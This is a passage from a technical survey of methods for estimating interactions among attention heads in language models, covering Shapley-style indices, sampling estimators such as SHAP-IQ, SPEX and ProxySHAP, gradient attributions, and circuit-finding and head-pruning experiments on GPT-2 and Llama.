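Under mean ablation, Aghilar and colleagues found no coalition in which head 9.0 added more than 0.034 or head 10.1 more than 0.106. They may have missed some coalitions, but these two heads look like weak backups with either replacement. Head 10.10, however, adds about 1 in at least one coalition. That coalition may lack heads other than the name movers, so this result doesn't contradict the first column.

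Two further results suggest that the ablation value is not the main explanation. Gong and colleagues' ranking kept an AUC between 0.941 and 0.974 when they replaced zeros with averages, random samples or matched noise, though they drew all of these from ordinary task prompts, not from a matching prompt with other names. In the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured six pairs of MLP layers with both averages and matching prompts. The interactions had the same sign in every case and differed by less than 0.05.

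The difference between direct and total effects is a better candidate. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by what they write directly to the output, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the total effect of ablating them, including changes in later heads. Gong and colleagues measured both with the same ablation. Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contributions by 1.11 in total, but the damage from ablating the backups one at a time rose by only about 0.45. Other heads apparently make up for much of what any one backup adds, so a backup can write more of the right name once the name movers are removed and still be nearly as dispensable as before.

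One could settle the matter by measuring the eight heads with all three replacements on the same prompts, which would take 52 runs per prompt.

### Where enumeration stops

With all 1,024 scores, a researcher can calculate every index exactly, in both the original game and the damage game, and can check how well any short list of interactions predicts the rest. Disagreements between indices then can't come from sampling error in the choice of coalitions. The researcher still has to choose the players, prompts and replacement values, and the 26-head results show how much the choice of players can matter.

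Each additional head doubles the running time, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads. At the speed of the ten-head experiment, 20 heads would take 15 days and 26 heads about two and a half years. Hardware a thousand times faster would cut the time for 26 heads to a day, but 36 heads would still take more than two years.

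## Estimating interactions from a sample of ablations

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A pair's score is an average of mixed differences over coalitions of the other 142 heads. Each mixed difference takes four model runs for a pair and eight for a triple. Measuring every pair separately in 100 random coalitions would take about 4 million runs, and measuring every triple would take about 390 million.

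Researchers reduce the number of runs needed by using each run for many groups of players, or by assuming that most interactions are close to zero. Nearly all of them tested their estimators on games whose players are words, image patches or table columns. The estimators need only a way to obtain v(S), so they can also be used on attention heads, but those tests don't measure how accurate they are there.

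### Random orders

The simplest estimator of the Shapley value averages marginal contributions over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. One order of 144 heads takes 145 runs and gives one marginal contribution for each head.

The version for the Shapley interaction index uses an order for a given pair only if its two players are next to each other:

1. Draw a random order.
2. For each adjacent pair, compute the mixed difference with the players before the pair intact.
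3. Average each pair's results over the orders in which it was adjacent.

Adding the players in order already provides three of the four scores for each mixed difference, so each order takes 288 runs. An order contains only 143 adjacent pairs, so a given pair is adjacent in one order out of 72, and averaging one observation per pair takes about 20,700 runs. A given triple is adjacent in one order out of 3,432. The Shapley-Taylor index doesn't require adjacency, so every order gives an observation of every pair, but each order then takes 10,441 runs.

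### Using every run for every pair

Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, avoid this waste by rewriting each index as a weighted sum of scores:

I(S) = Σ w(T) v(T)

where the sum runs over all coalitions T. The weight w(T) depends only on the size of T and on how many members of S it contains. For a pair, it is positive if T contains both members or neither, and negative if T contains exactly one. In the toy model, all the weights of the Shapley interaction index for pairs are ½ or −½. The score of 6 for {A, C} therefore adds 3 to the pair AC and subtracts 3 from both AB and BC. One run contributes to all three pairs.

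SHAP-IQ estimates this sum in three steps:

1. Run the model on all coalitions of the smallest and largest sizes, as far as the budget allows.
2. Draw coalitions of the remaining sizes at random, each with a known probability p(T).
3. For every group S, average w(T)v(T)/p(T) over the draws and add the exact part from step 1.

The estimate is correct on average for any game, so it requires no assumption about which interactions exist. On 50 film reviews with 14 words each, it was more accurate than estimates from random orders for both the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor. But when Fumagalli and colleagues combined the estimates into n-Shapley Values, they got better results by keeping only the exact part, evidently because the random draws added more noise than information.

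The estimate is noisy because the estimator multiplies whole scores rather than differences between scores. Suppose C adds 100 to the score, and A and B add 1 only when both are intact. If each player is intact with probability ½, every draw contributes 4v(T) or −4v(T) to the Banzhaf interaction of A and B. The standard deviation of these contributions is about 280, almost all of it due to C, even though C does not interact with A or B. Estimating an interaction of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 320,000 runs.

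*SVARM-IQ* (2024) reduces the noise by stratification. For each group, it sorts the sampled coalitions by which of the group's members are intact and by how many other players are intact. A pair of heads in GPT-2 small has 4 × 143 = 572 of these strata. The method averages the scores within each stratum, then combines the averages using the index's weights. This corrects for chance differences in how many coalitions fall into each stratum, but scores can still vary within a stratum because, in the example, C is intact in some of its coalitions and ablated in others. The same sample can be used to estimate several indices, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one beforehand.

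### Fitting all the scores together

Regression removes C's influence altogether. It uses the kind of fit that defines Faith-Shap, but only on the sampled coalitions, with one coefficient for each group of up to k players. With three players and k = 2, there are seven coefficients, counting the constant. In the example, seven suitable runs determine them exactly, however large C's effect is.

This regression requires small interactions above order k and at least as many runs as unknowns. With 144 heads, there are 10,441 unknowns at order two and 497,785 at order three. KernelSHAP-IQ, a 2024 method, extends this kind of regression from Faith-Shap to the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices. Thies and colleagues describe it as accurate but too computationally demanding when there are many players or the order is high.

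In the comparison by Fumagalli and colleagues, regression estimated Faith-Shap more accurately than SHAP-IQ did on the film reviews, but less accurately on synthetic games with 30 players and 50 AND terms of random sizes. Many of those terms involve far more than two players, and a second-order regression can't represent them.

### The parity basis

The remaining estimators don't list all groups up to some order. They search for a small number of important ones, and two of them do this in a third basis, besides the AND and OR terms. In the parity basis, each group T contributes its coefficient F(T) with a plus sign if an even number of its members are intact and with a minus sign if an odd number are:

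v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S)

The first sum runs over all groups T and the second over all coalitions S. This is the Fourier transform for functions of on-off variables. A researcher who has the coefficients can convert them into dividends:

m(T) = (−2)^|T| × Σ F(U)

where the sum runs over all groups U that contain T. For the toy model:

| Group | Parity coefficient | Dividend |
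|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 0 |
| A | −0.75 | 0 |
| B | −0.75 | 0 |
| C | −2.25 | 0 |
| AB | −0.75 | 0 |
| AC | 0.75 | 6 |
| BC | 0.75 | 6 |
| ABC | 0.75 | −6 |

For example, the dividend of AC is 4 × (0.75 + 0.75) = 6. The Banzhaf interaction index of T is (−2)^|T| F(T), with no sum. This gives 1.5 for A, 4.5 for C and −3 for AB, as before.

The main advantage of the parity basis is its stability. Each parity coefficient is an average of all the scores, each taken with a plus or minus sign, so noise in the scores doesn't grow as it does in high-order dividends. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that an earlier algorithm, which searched for dividends directly, failed in practice for this reason.

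Converting back to dividends can bring the problem back, because the factor (−2)^|T| magnifies any error. A surrogate that predicts nearly every ablation well can therefore still give completely wrong dividends. In the earlier example of ten redundant paths, where any one path is enough for a score of 6, the constant parity coefficient is 5.994 and the other 1,023 are −0.006 each. An estimator that drops the small coefficients predicts 5.994 for every coalition, which is almost exactly right for all but the empty one. But it implies dividends of 0, when the true ones are 6 or −6.

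### Recovering a few large coefficients

SPEX assumes that only a few parity coefficients are large and designs the ablations so that each of these can be isolated:

1. Give every player a random label of eight bits. For each of the 256 possible patterns of eight bits, run the model with a player intact only if its label and the pattern have an odd number of 1s in common.
2. Apply the parity transform to these 256 scores. The result is 256 sums, and every coefficient of the full game is part of exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
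3. Repeat the runs with a fixed set of players switched, so that intact ones become ablated and ablated ones intact. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched players. The pattern of signs over many such sets identifies the group.
4. Do all this for three different labelings. Whenever one of them reveals a coefficient, subtract it from the sums of the other two. This can leave a single large coefficient where there were two. Continue until nothing new appears.

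Switching one player at a time would identify any group but would require 144 sets for 144 heads. SPEX needs only 40 because it takes its sets from an error-correcting code, which engineers use to send messages over noisy channels. In its basic form, the code can identify a group if its members and the wrong signs total at most five. It can therefore identify a group of three despite two wrong signs, but a group of five only if every sign is right. A refinement that uses how clear each sign is can sometimes correct more errors.

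Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 players. Kang and colleagues list 31,488 runs (3 labelings × 256 patterns × 41 versions) for 93 to 215 players at their standard setting, and 7,872 at a reduced one. For GPT-2 small, the standard setting provides only about three runs per pair of heads, although the search also covers about 481 million groups of five.

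They compared surrogate fit on random maskings that the methods had not used, with words or sentences as the players:

| Task | Players | SPEX | Second-order regression | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 | 0.82 | too large | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | too large | 0.59 |
| Questions on several articles | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
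| Questions on several articles | 64–127 | 0.63 | too large | 0.53 |
| Questions on one paragraph | 256–511 | 0.48 | too large | 0.44 |

Interactions matter in these models, since SPEX always predicts better than an additive fit. But SPEX still leaves about half of the variation unexplained in some question-answering tasks. In the film reviews, it found an average of 370 coefficients for the shortest texts and only 82 for the longest, while its fit fell from 1.00 to 0.71. Because the fit also got worse, the lower count probably means that SPEX missed many small interactions in the long reviews, not that those reviews involve fewer.

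### Boosted trees as a stand-in

ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it relies on hierarchy, the pattern that a group with a large coefficient usually has smaller subgroups with large coefficients too. Butler and colleagues tested this pattern on 20 inputs each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. They ran SPEX until its surrogate fit exceeded 0.9, then listed the groups with the largest coefficients. For each group, they removed one member at a time and calculated the share of the resulting subgroups (AB, AC and BC for the group ABC) that were also on the list. The average share was above 80 percent for every list length they tried.

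This is weaker evidence about how a network works than it may seem, because a single AND gate already produces a perfect hierarchy in the parity basis. A five-way AND gate has 32 parity coefficients of equal size, one for each subgroup, although its only dividend is of order five. High hierarchy therefore doesn't show that the network builds complex interactions out of simpler ones. It does justify a search that starts with small groups, which is how ProxySPEX uses it:

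1. Draw random coalitions, with each player equally likely to be intact or ablated, and run the model on them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores. A decision tree predicts a score by checking whether certain players are intact, one after another. Boosting adds many trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the parity coefficients of the fitted trees and keep the largest.
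4. Optionally, refit those coefficients to the original scores by regression.

The toy model needs only one tree. If C is ablated, the score is 0. If C and A are both intact, the score is 6. If C is intact but A is ablated, the score is 6 when B is intact and 0 when B is ablated. These four outcomes determine all eight parity coefficients.

A rule applied from the ends of the tree upward gives the coefficients. Where a tree checks player i, let L(T) be group T's coefficient in the branch where i is ablated, and R(T) its coefficient in the branch where i is intact. T then gets (L(T) + R(T))/2, and T together with i gets (L(T) − R(T))/2. At the last check in the toy tree, the score is 0 if B is ablated and 6 if B is intact, so the constant is 3 and B's coefficient is −3. Applying the rule at A and then at C gives the values in the table above.

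ProxySPEX matched SPEX's surrogate fit with about a tenth of the runs, roughly 2,000 instead of 20,000 for 100 players. It was only about 3 times as fast for a small sentiment model and 5 times as fast for a larger image-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fit of the full list.

These savings are modest for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. The largest budget in Butler and colleagues' main comparison was 8n log₂n runs, or about 8,300 for 144 heads. Ablating each head alone and all 10,296 pairs takes only slightly more runs and requires no estimation. Sampling saves far more runs for larger groups or larger models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs, while 8n log₂n is about 82,000.

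### Adding a correction

The coefficients from step 3 describe the trees and not the model. If the trees fit poorly, more accurate calculations on them don't help. Thies and colleagues therefore add a correction in their method, ProxySHAP, which relies on the linearity axiom. An index of the model equals the same index of the trees plus that of the residual game, the scores minus the trees' predictions. The steps are:

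1. Draw coalitions, choosing a size at random and then a coalition of that size, and run the model on them.
2. Fit boosted trees to the scores.
3. Calculate the index exactly for the trees.
4. Subtract the trees' predictions from the sampled scores, and apply SHAP-IQ's weighted averages to what remains.
5. Add the results of steps 3 and 4.

In the earlier example, once the trees capture C's effect of 100, only A and B matter in the residual. Even if the trees miss that pair entirely, about 12 runs give the same standard error as 320,000 runs without the trees.

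Step 3 doesn't use parity coefficients, of which a tree of depth d can have up to 4ᵈ. It adds up one contribution from each leaf, the end of a path through a tree. A leaf specifies some players that must be intact and some that must be ablated. For the Shapley interaction of a group S whose members all appear on the path, the leaf contributes its score multiplied by

(−1)ᵘ / [ (a + b + 1) × (a + b choose a) ]

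where u is the number of members of S that must be ablated, and a and b are the numbers of other players that must be intact and ablated. Leaves whose paths omit a member of S contribute nothing.

The toy tree has two leaves, each with a score of 6. The first requires C and A to be intact. The second requires C and B to be intact and A to be ablated. Only the second leaf contributes to AB. It has u = 1, a = 1 and b = 0, so its contribution is 6 × (−½) = −3. For AC, the two leaves contribute 6 and −3, for a total of 3. Both results match the exact index. In most tests, this calculation was between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than computing the index through parity coefficients.

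### Why the correction becomes noisy

Thies and colleagues prove that, with m independently sampled coalitions, the variance of the weighted averages for a Shapley interaction of order k is at most proportional to

M² × nᵏ⁻¹ / m

for k of at least 2, where M is the largest absolute score in the game. For single players, log n replaces the power of n. They also prove that some games reach this rate, so a better proof couldn't lower it for all games.

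The reason is that the index gives a large weight to some coalitions that the sample rarely includes. For a pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the index gives a weight of 1/143 to the coalition in which only those two are ablated. But a draw selects coalitions of that size with a probability of 1/145, and there are 10,296 of them, so the chance of drawing this one is about 1 in 1.5 million. To be right on average, the estimator has to multiply that coalition's score by 10,440 whenever it is drawn. For a triple, the corresponding multiplier is 497,640.

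The contribution to the variance is the weight times the multiplier times the squared score, which is about 73 times the squared score for the pair and 3,500 times for the triple. In general, there are about nᵏ/k! coalitions of the relevant size, and the index's weight contributes a factor of about 1/n, so this multiple of the squared score grows roughly as nᵏ⁻¹.

The proof doesn't cover ProxySHAP exactly, because the method uses the same coalitions to fit the trees and to correct them. Separate samples would satisfy the proof's assumptions, but they gave less accurate results in the tests. The experiments still follow the predicted pattern. With enough runs, the correction improved estimates of pair interactions in games with up to 90 players, but it made estimates of triple interactions worse in games with more than 30. Thies and colleagues recommend using the correction mainly with fewer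 than 30 players, and in larger games only if the number of samples is far above nᵏ⁻¹, which for 144 heads is 144 for pairs and 20,736 for triples.

### Results on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets with between 12 and 1,776 players, usually explaining 30 predictions from each. They measured the squared error of the estimated interactions relative to the squared size of the true ones. ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error with both few and many runs, often by several orders of magnitude. The clearest exceptions were pair interactions in games with about 30 players, where KernelSHAP-IQ was sometimes more accurate given enough runs.

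The datasets favor the method in one respect. In 24 of them, including every dataset with more than 35 players, the model under study is itself a set of boosted trees. This is because the true interactions of such large games are only available for models with a special structure. Thies and colleagues acknowledge the potential bias and point to other games in which the advantage remained, including synthetic games with 70 and 90 players and an image-text model with 60 to 72 players. The true interactions are unknown for the image-text model, so the comparison there tests how well the estimates predict the model's responses to masking. The correction did not improve those estimates and made the calculation about ten times slower.

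The only purely linguistic dataset consists of 14-word film reviews. None of the 54 uses attention heads or other internal components as players, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the kind of redundancy found in the indirect object circuit.

### Games that defeat the estimators

The sparsity assumption fails if every pair of heads interacts weakly and with about the same strength. SPEX sorts the coefficients into 256 sums, so each sum would contain about 40 of the 10,296 pairwise coefficients, and no single pair would stand out. A second-order regression would recover all of these coefficients exactly from a suitable set of 10,441 runs.

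The low-order and hierarchy assumptions both fail for a three-way XOR, where the score depends on whether an odd number of three particular heads are intact. A second-order regression on all coalitions detects no effect, because fixing the state of one or two of the heads doesn't change the average score. Boosted trees have the same problem, because each split is on the player that most improves the prediction, and no first split helps here. If the splits were random, the first two would both be among the three heads in one case out of 3,432. SPEX handles this game easily because the game has only one parity coefficient besides the constant. Boosted trees did badly for the same reason in a simulation by Butler and colleagues, which had ten random groups of five interacting players and no smaller interactions.

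A large AND gate causes a different problem, with the sample rather than the method of analysis. Suppose ten particular heads must all be intact for a score of 6. If each head is intact with probability ½, as in ProxySPEX, only one coalition in 1,024 includes all ten. A sample of 2,000 would contain about two nonzero scores, too few to identify the heads. Choosing the coalition's size first, as ProxySHAP does, raises the share to one in 11. Ablating one head at a time in the intact model also reveals all ten, and takes 145 runs.

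The same consideration applies to predicting the effect of disabling a few heads. When each of 144 heads is intact with probability ½, a coalition nearly always has between 54 and 90 intact heads. Ablating only the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit reverses the model's preference between the names, so the behavior may be absent in most of these coalitions. A surrogate could therefore fit such a sample well but predict poorly for a model with 140 heads intact. A researcher interested in small ablations could draw coalitions in which most heads are intact and test the surrogate on those.

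### Players that are partly present

All these methods switch players fully on or off. Gradients instead measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each component. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to compute them for all components, however many there are.

The connection to the Shapley value comes from letting each player be intact with some probability. If a, b and c are these probabilities in the toy model, the expected score is

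f(a, b, c) = 6c(a + b − ab)

Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that you can compute each player's Shapley value by raising all the probabilities together from 0 to 1 and averaging the player's gradient along the way. At a common probability t, the gradient for A is 6t(1 − t), which averages 1, and the gradient for C is 6(2t − t²), which averages 4.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, apply this idea to a network's actual inputs or activations. Let x be the normal values, x′ the replacement values and Y the model's score. Player i receives

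(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂Y/∂xᵢ dt

where t goes from 0 to 1 and the gradient is taken at x′ + t(x − x′). In practice, one averages the gradients at a few dozen values of t. The credits add up to the full change in score, as Shapley values do. Economists know this rule as the Aumann-Shapley value, which divides costs or profits among goods that come in continuous amounts.

Integrated gradients equal the Shapley values for the toy function f, but not for networks in general, because an activation at half strength isn't the same as one that is intact half of the time. Suppose the score is x₁²x₂, and both values go from 0 to 1. If each value can only be 0 or 1, the score is an AND gate, and each player has a Shapley value of ½. Integrated gradients give ⅔ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂, because the score is twice as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ when both increase together. Integrated gradients therefore depend on intermediate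 states that on-off ablations never produce.

Attribution patching takes less compute. It multiplies the gradient at a single point, usually the intact model, by the change in each activation. This estimates the effect of ablating each component individually, using only two forward passes and one backward pass. Because the estimate is linear, it ignores curvature in a component's own effect and can be wrong even for a single ablation. It also ignores interactions, since the predicted damage from ablating several components is always the sum of the separate predictions.

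In the toy function f, the gradients at the intact model are 0 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C. The shortcut therefore predicts no damage from ablating both A and B, but the actual damage is 6. The second derivative with respect to A and B contains the missing information. At the intact model it is −6, which is the pair's damage dividend with its sign reversed. Integrated gradients give A and B credit because both are only partly present along most of the path, but like Shapley values, they don't measure the interaction separately.

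## Tests on whole language models

Estimating interactions takes extra model runs, which are worthwhile only if they lead to better circuits or better choices of which heads to remove. In studies from 2025 and 2026, using interactions improved the choice of heads in some tests, but in the broadest comparison, exact scores for single heads did almost as well.

### Pruning heads in Llama

ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to a sample of ablations. Butler and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, so each game had 96 heads as players. The score was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. For each block of layers, they drew 5,000 random subsets of heads and zeroed the outputs of the block's other heads. At 1.7 seconds per subset, each block took about two and a half hours on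 one GPU.

They then fitted two surrogates, ProxySPEX and LASSO, to the same 5,000 scores. LASSO is a linear model that gives each head a single coefficient and sets small coefficients to zero. For each surrogate, they found the subset of a given size with the highest predicted accuracy and tested it on the remaining 111 questions. ProxySPEX's subsets did better than LASSO's in all three blocks and at all three sizes. They also did better than the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size.

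Since both surrogates used the same data, this is good evidence that interactions help decide which heads to keep. But the test set is small. Each question is worth 0.9 points, and at 70 percent accuracy the standard error is more than 4 points, so a narrow lead in any one setting could be due to chance. The random subsets also nearly always kept between 33 and 63 of the 96 heads, so the surrogates had little data on much lighter or heavier pruning.

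In deeper layers, interactions accounted for a markedly larger share of the variation in the fitted scores, especially interactions within a layer. The procedure may create some of these interactions. After zeroing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining outputs in each layer to compensate, doubling them when 16 of 32 heads were left. Removing a head therefore changes the strength of every other head in its layer, even in a network that only adds their outputs. The scaling was the same at every depth, so it doesn't obviously explain why the interactions' share grew. Repeating the experiment without scaling would show how much of the interaction comes from the model.

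### Finding heads without modeling interactions

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat interactions between heads as noise. They ablate random subsets of heads, ablating each head about equally often, and fit a LASSO model to the resulting accuracies. This is an application of compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers from few measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero. If only k of N heads matter and their effects add, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k log(N/k) instead of N.

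Ablating five heads found with 100 runs in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by an average of 41 points. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only 1 point. Two of the heads, 16.21 and 15.13, account for 35 points by themselves.

Their comparison with slower searches nevertheless suggests that interactions matter. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when they ablated the five heads each search selected.

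| Task | Largest single-head effects (1,024 runs) | Retesting all heads after each removal (5,120 runs) | Compressed sensing (100–200 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 47.9 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Code | 17.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 | 34.5 |

Retesting can find a substitute head once the head it replaces is gone, and this method did more damage on every task. Compressed sensing did nearly as much damage on swearing, probably because it fits an additive model to random subsets of heads instead of ablating heads one at a time. Each coefficient is a head's average effect across many damaged networks. In the toy model, ablating A alone has no effect, but an additive fit to all eight coalitions gives A its Banzhaf value of 1.5. Such a fit can therefore show that a head matters without identifying the heads it interacts with.

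Bair and colleagues also compared their method with ProxySPEX on math heads. Ablating their method's top five heads after 300 runs lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.1 points, and ablating ProxySPEX's top five after 500 runs lowered it by 41.9. They conclude that modeling interactions is unnecessary for this purpose.

The comparison is uneven. ProxySPEX had a tenth of the runs that Butler and colleagues had used for a block of this size, but it searched only the 96 heads in layers 14 to 16, which include both 16.21 and 15.13. Compressed sensing searched all 1,024. The result also varies a good deal between runs of the same method, since 300 runs of compressed sensing gave an average drop of 52.4 points in another experiment in the paper. Finding a few dominant heads is also easier for an additive model than choosing dozens of heads to keep.

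### A game about attention positions

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) also uses Harsanyi dividends, in a pruning method. For each of 500 math problems, Bouchaffra records the positions each head attends to most strongly. The value of a coalition of heads is the entropy of their combined records, which measures how much the records vary from problem to problem. The game involves no ablation, and its dividends describe how closely the heads' attention patterns are related rather than how the heads affect the output.

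The entropy of 500 examples cannot exceed ln 500 = 6.215, which it reaches when every example has a different record. The pair dividends in the first layer of BERT, an older language model, are nearly all 6.215. Bouchaffra calculates them as the two single entropies minus the joint one, so this is the result one would get if nearly every problem produced a unique record for each head:

6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215 = 6.215

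Two unrelated heads would then have the same dividend. The main finding, that all triples have negative dividends, could arise in the same way, because three such heads have a dividend of −6.215. One head in GPT-2 has a lower entropy. If its entropy is set to 5.403 and all other entropies to 6.215, a triple containing that head has a dividend of −5.403, exactly the value Bouchaffra reports. The dividends may therefore reflect the small sample rather than redundancy among heads.

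To rank heads for pruning, Bouchaffra adds half of each pair dividend to a head's own entropy and ignores larger coalitions, arguing that their interactions are weak or mostly redundant. But the triple dividends are about as large as the pair dividends, and in a layer of 12 heads, each head belongs to 11 pairs and 55 triples. With dividends of size 6.215, the pairs add 34 to a head's score, and the triples would subtract 114. If the joint entropies are all at their maximum, the pairs don't affect the ranking, and the method prunes the heads with the lowest entropy.

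Pruning 20 percent of GPT-2's heads this way raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while random pruning raised it to about 38. Random pruning sometimes did better when Bouchaffra removed 12 percent of heads or fewer. The experiment didn't compare this method with single-head ablation, so it can't show whether the dividends helped.

### Circuits to keep and circuits to remove

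The smallest set of connections that can perform a task often differs from the smallest set whose removal stops it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) works out the difference for AND gates, OR gates, and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs.

| Gate | Inputs needed to keep its effect | Inputs to remove to stop its effect | Inputs found by noising | Inputs found by denoising |
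|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All | One | All | None or one |
| OR | One | All | None or one | All |
| ADDER | All | All | All | All |

For the entries marked "none or one", the result depends on the search method. Noising each input of an OR gate separately finds none of them. A search that tests the inputs in turn and keeps the unneeded ones ablated finds one, because the last remaining input becomes necessary.

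One method searches for circuits with both noising and denoising and compares the results. It labels an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. The tests used GPT-2 small, with three tasks, three search algorithms and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising did more damage than removing one of the same size found with noising alone. Searches that used both also agreed more closely when repeated from different random starting points.

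The combined circuits were mostly no better at preserving the behavior, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show an advantage over existing circuits. Their analysis predicts this result, because keeping one input per OR gate is enough to preserve the behavior.

The labels fit what researchers know about the indirect object circuit. The inputs to OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The inputs to AND gates usually came from heads with different functions, such as a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head feeding an induction head. But the labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising search keeps too few edges, ADDER ones look like OR ones. Chen and colleagues therefore make the two circuits equal in size, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't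 guarantee correct labels. Components whose effects change sign fit none of the three labels.

### Learning a ranking from sets of heads

JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced in *Slaying the Hydra*, looks for heads to remove. It works as follows:

1. Give every head a score, starting at zero.
2. Draw several sets of k heads at random, favoring heads with higher scores.
3. For each set, replace the heads' activations with those from an altered prompt and measure the joint damage.
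4. Use gradients to adjust the scores so that damaging sets become more likely.
5. Repeat, reducing k when the top of the ranking settles or the steps for that size run out.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the set size k falls from 142 to 71, 43, 21 and then 7. A large set can include both a head and its backup, which reveals their joint damage. Smaller sets then help separate the heads that matter from those that merely appeared alongside them. The final ranking comes mainly from the gradients each head received during training, with a limit on how much any one step can count.

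JuntaLearner can also pin some of the later heads, holding them at their values from the normal run so that they cannot compensate for the ablation. In the rock-throwing example, pinning would hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle, so Suzy's throw would make a difference. In the indirect object circuit, noising the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. With pinning, the average effect over different choices of pinned heads was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

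Pinning cannot reveal every kind of redundancy. In the toy model, B already works at full strength before anyone ablates A, so holding B at its normal value leaves the score at 6.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train a ranking to keep the behavior. At each step, their method draws a random number k and gives component i the weight

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

where sᵢ is the component's score, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and c is chosen so that all the weights add up to k. The component's output is then a mixture, with weight αᵢ on what it computes in the current run and the rest on its activation from an altered prompt. Training adjusts the scores to preserve the behavior across all values of k. The result is a series of circuits in which each contains all the smaller ones, like Russian nesting dolls.

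Both methods account for interactions by testing components together, but neither reports which components interact. They should also rank the inputs to OR and AND gates differently. For an OR gate, a method that learns what to keep gains little from ranking more than one input highly. The same is true for an AND gate when a method learns what to remove.

### Results on fifteen combinations of model and task

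Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The five tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction, and remembering which object is in which box. Besides faithfulness, they used two measures, which they call kill and net:

removal (kill) = damage from ablating the circuit / damage from ablating all heads

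specificity (net) = removal, capped at 1 − average removal on the other tasks

Improvements on other tasks count as zero. For example, suppose a circuit has a removal score of 0.8 on its own task and 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2 on four others. Its specificity is 0.8 − 0.6/4 = 0.65. This measure penalizes heads that many tasks depend on. Bair and colleagues found several such heads, including head 1.29 in Llama-3.1-8B, whose ablation lowered math accuracy by 81 points and code accuracy by 63.

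The table shows averages over circuit sizes, weighted toward small circuits. Single-head noising measures effects exactly, while attribution patching and integrated gradients estimate them from gradients.

| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity | Lowest specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default for each model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
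| Single-head noising, ranked by signed effect | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Single-head noising, ranked by absolute size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Attribution patching, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

With default settings, JuntaLearner beats signed single-head noising by only 0.01 on removal and specificity, and ties it on faithfulness. Ranking the same single-head effects by absolute size does 0.08 worse on removal, so how negative effects were treated mattered more than whether interactions were modeled. The tuned results are somewhat optimistic because Vaidyanathan and colleagues picked the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each model and task, using the same measures that the table reports. They also chose the default settings by median score on these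 five tasks.

The advantage is clearer on Llama, where the default beat every baseline on all three measures with the tasks pooled. It was also faster than exact noising there, taking 14 to 16 minutes to train on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes. Exact noising needs a separate run for each of 1,024 heads on every prompt, while JuntaLearner uses a fixed number of runs regardless of the number of heads. But on the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was 2 to 8 times slower than exact noising. These times exclude the search for good settings, which covered 158 configurations on Llama alone.

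Vaidyanathan and colleagues think the clearest sign that interactions matter is the benefit of starting with large sets. They fitted a statistical model to their training runs and estimated that starting with large sets and shrinking them works better than using single heads throughout, on all three measures in all three models. But each of the nine estimated gains is smaller than its standard deviation, so this evidence is weak.

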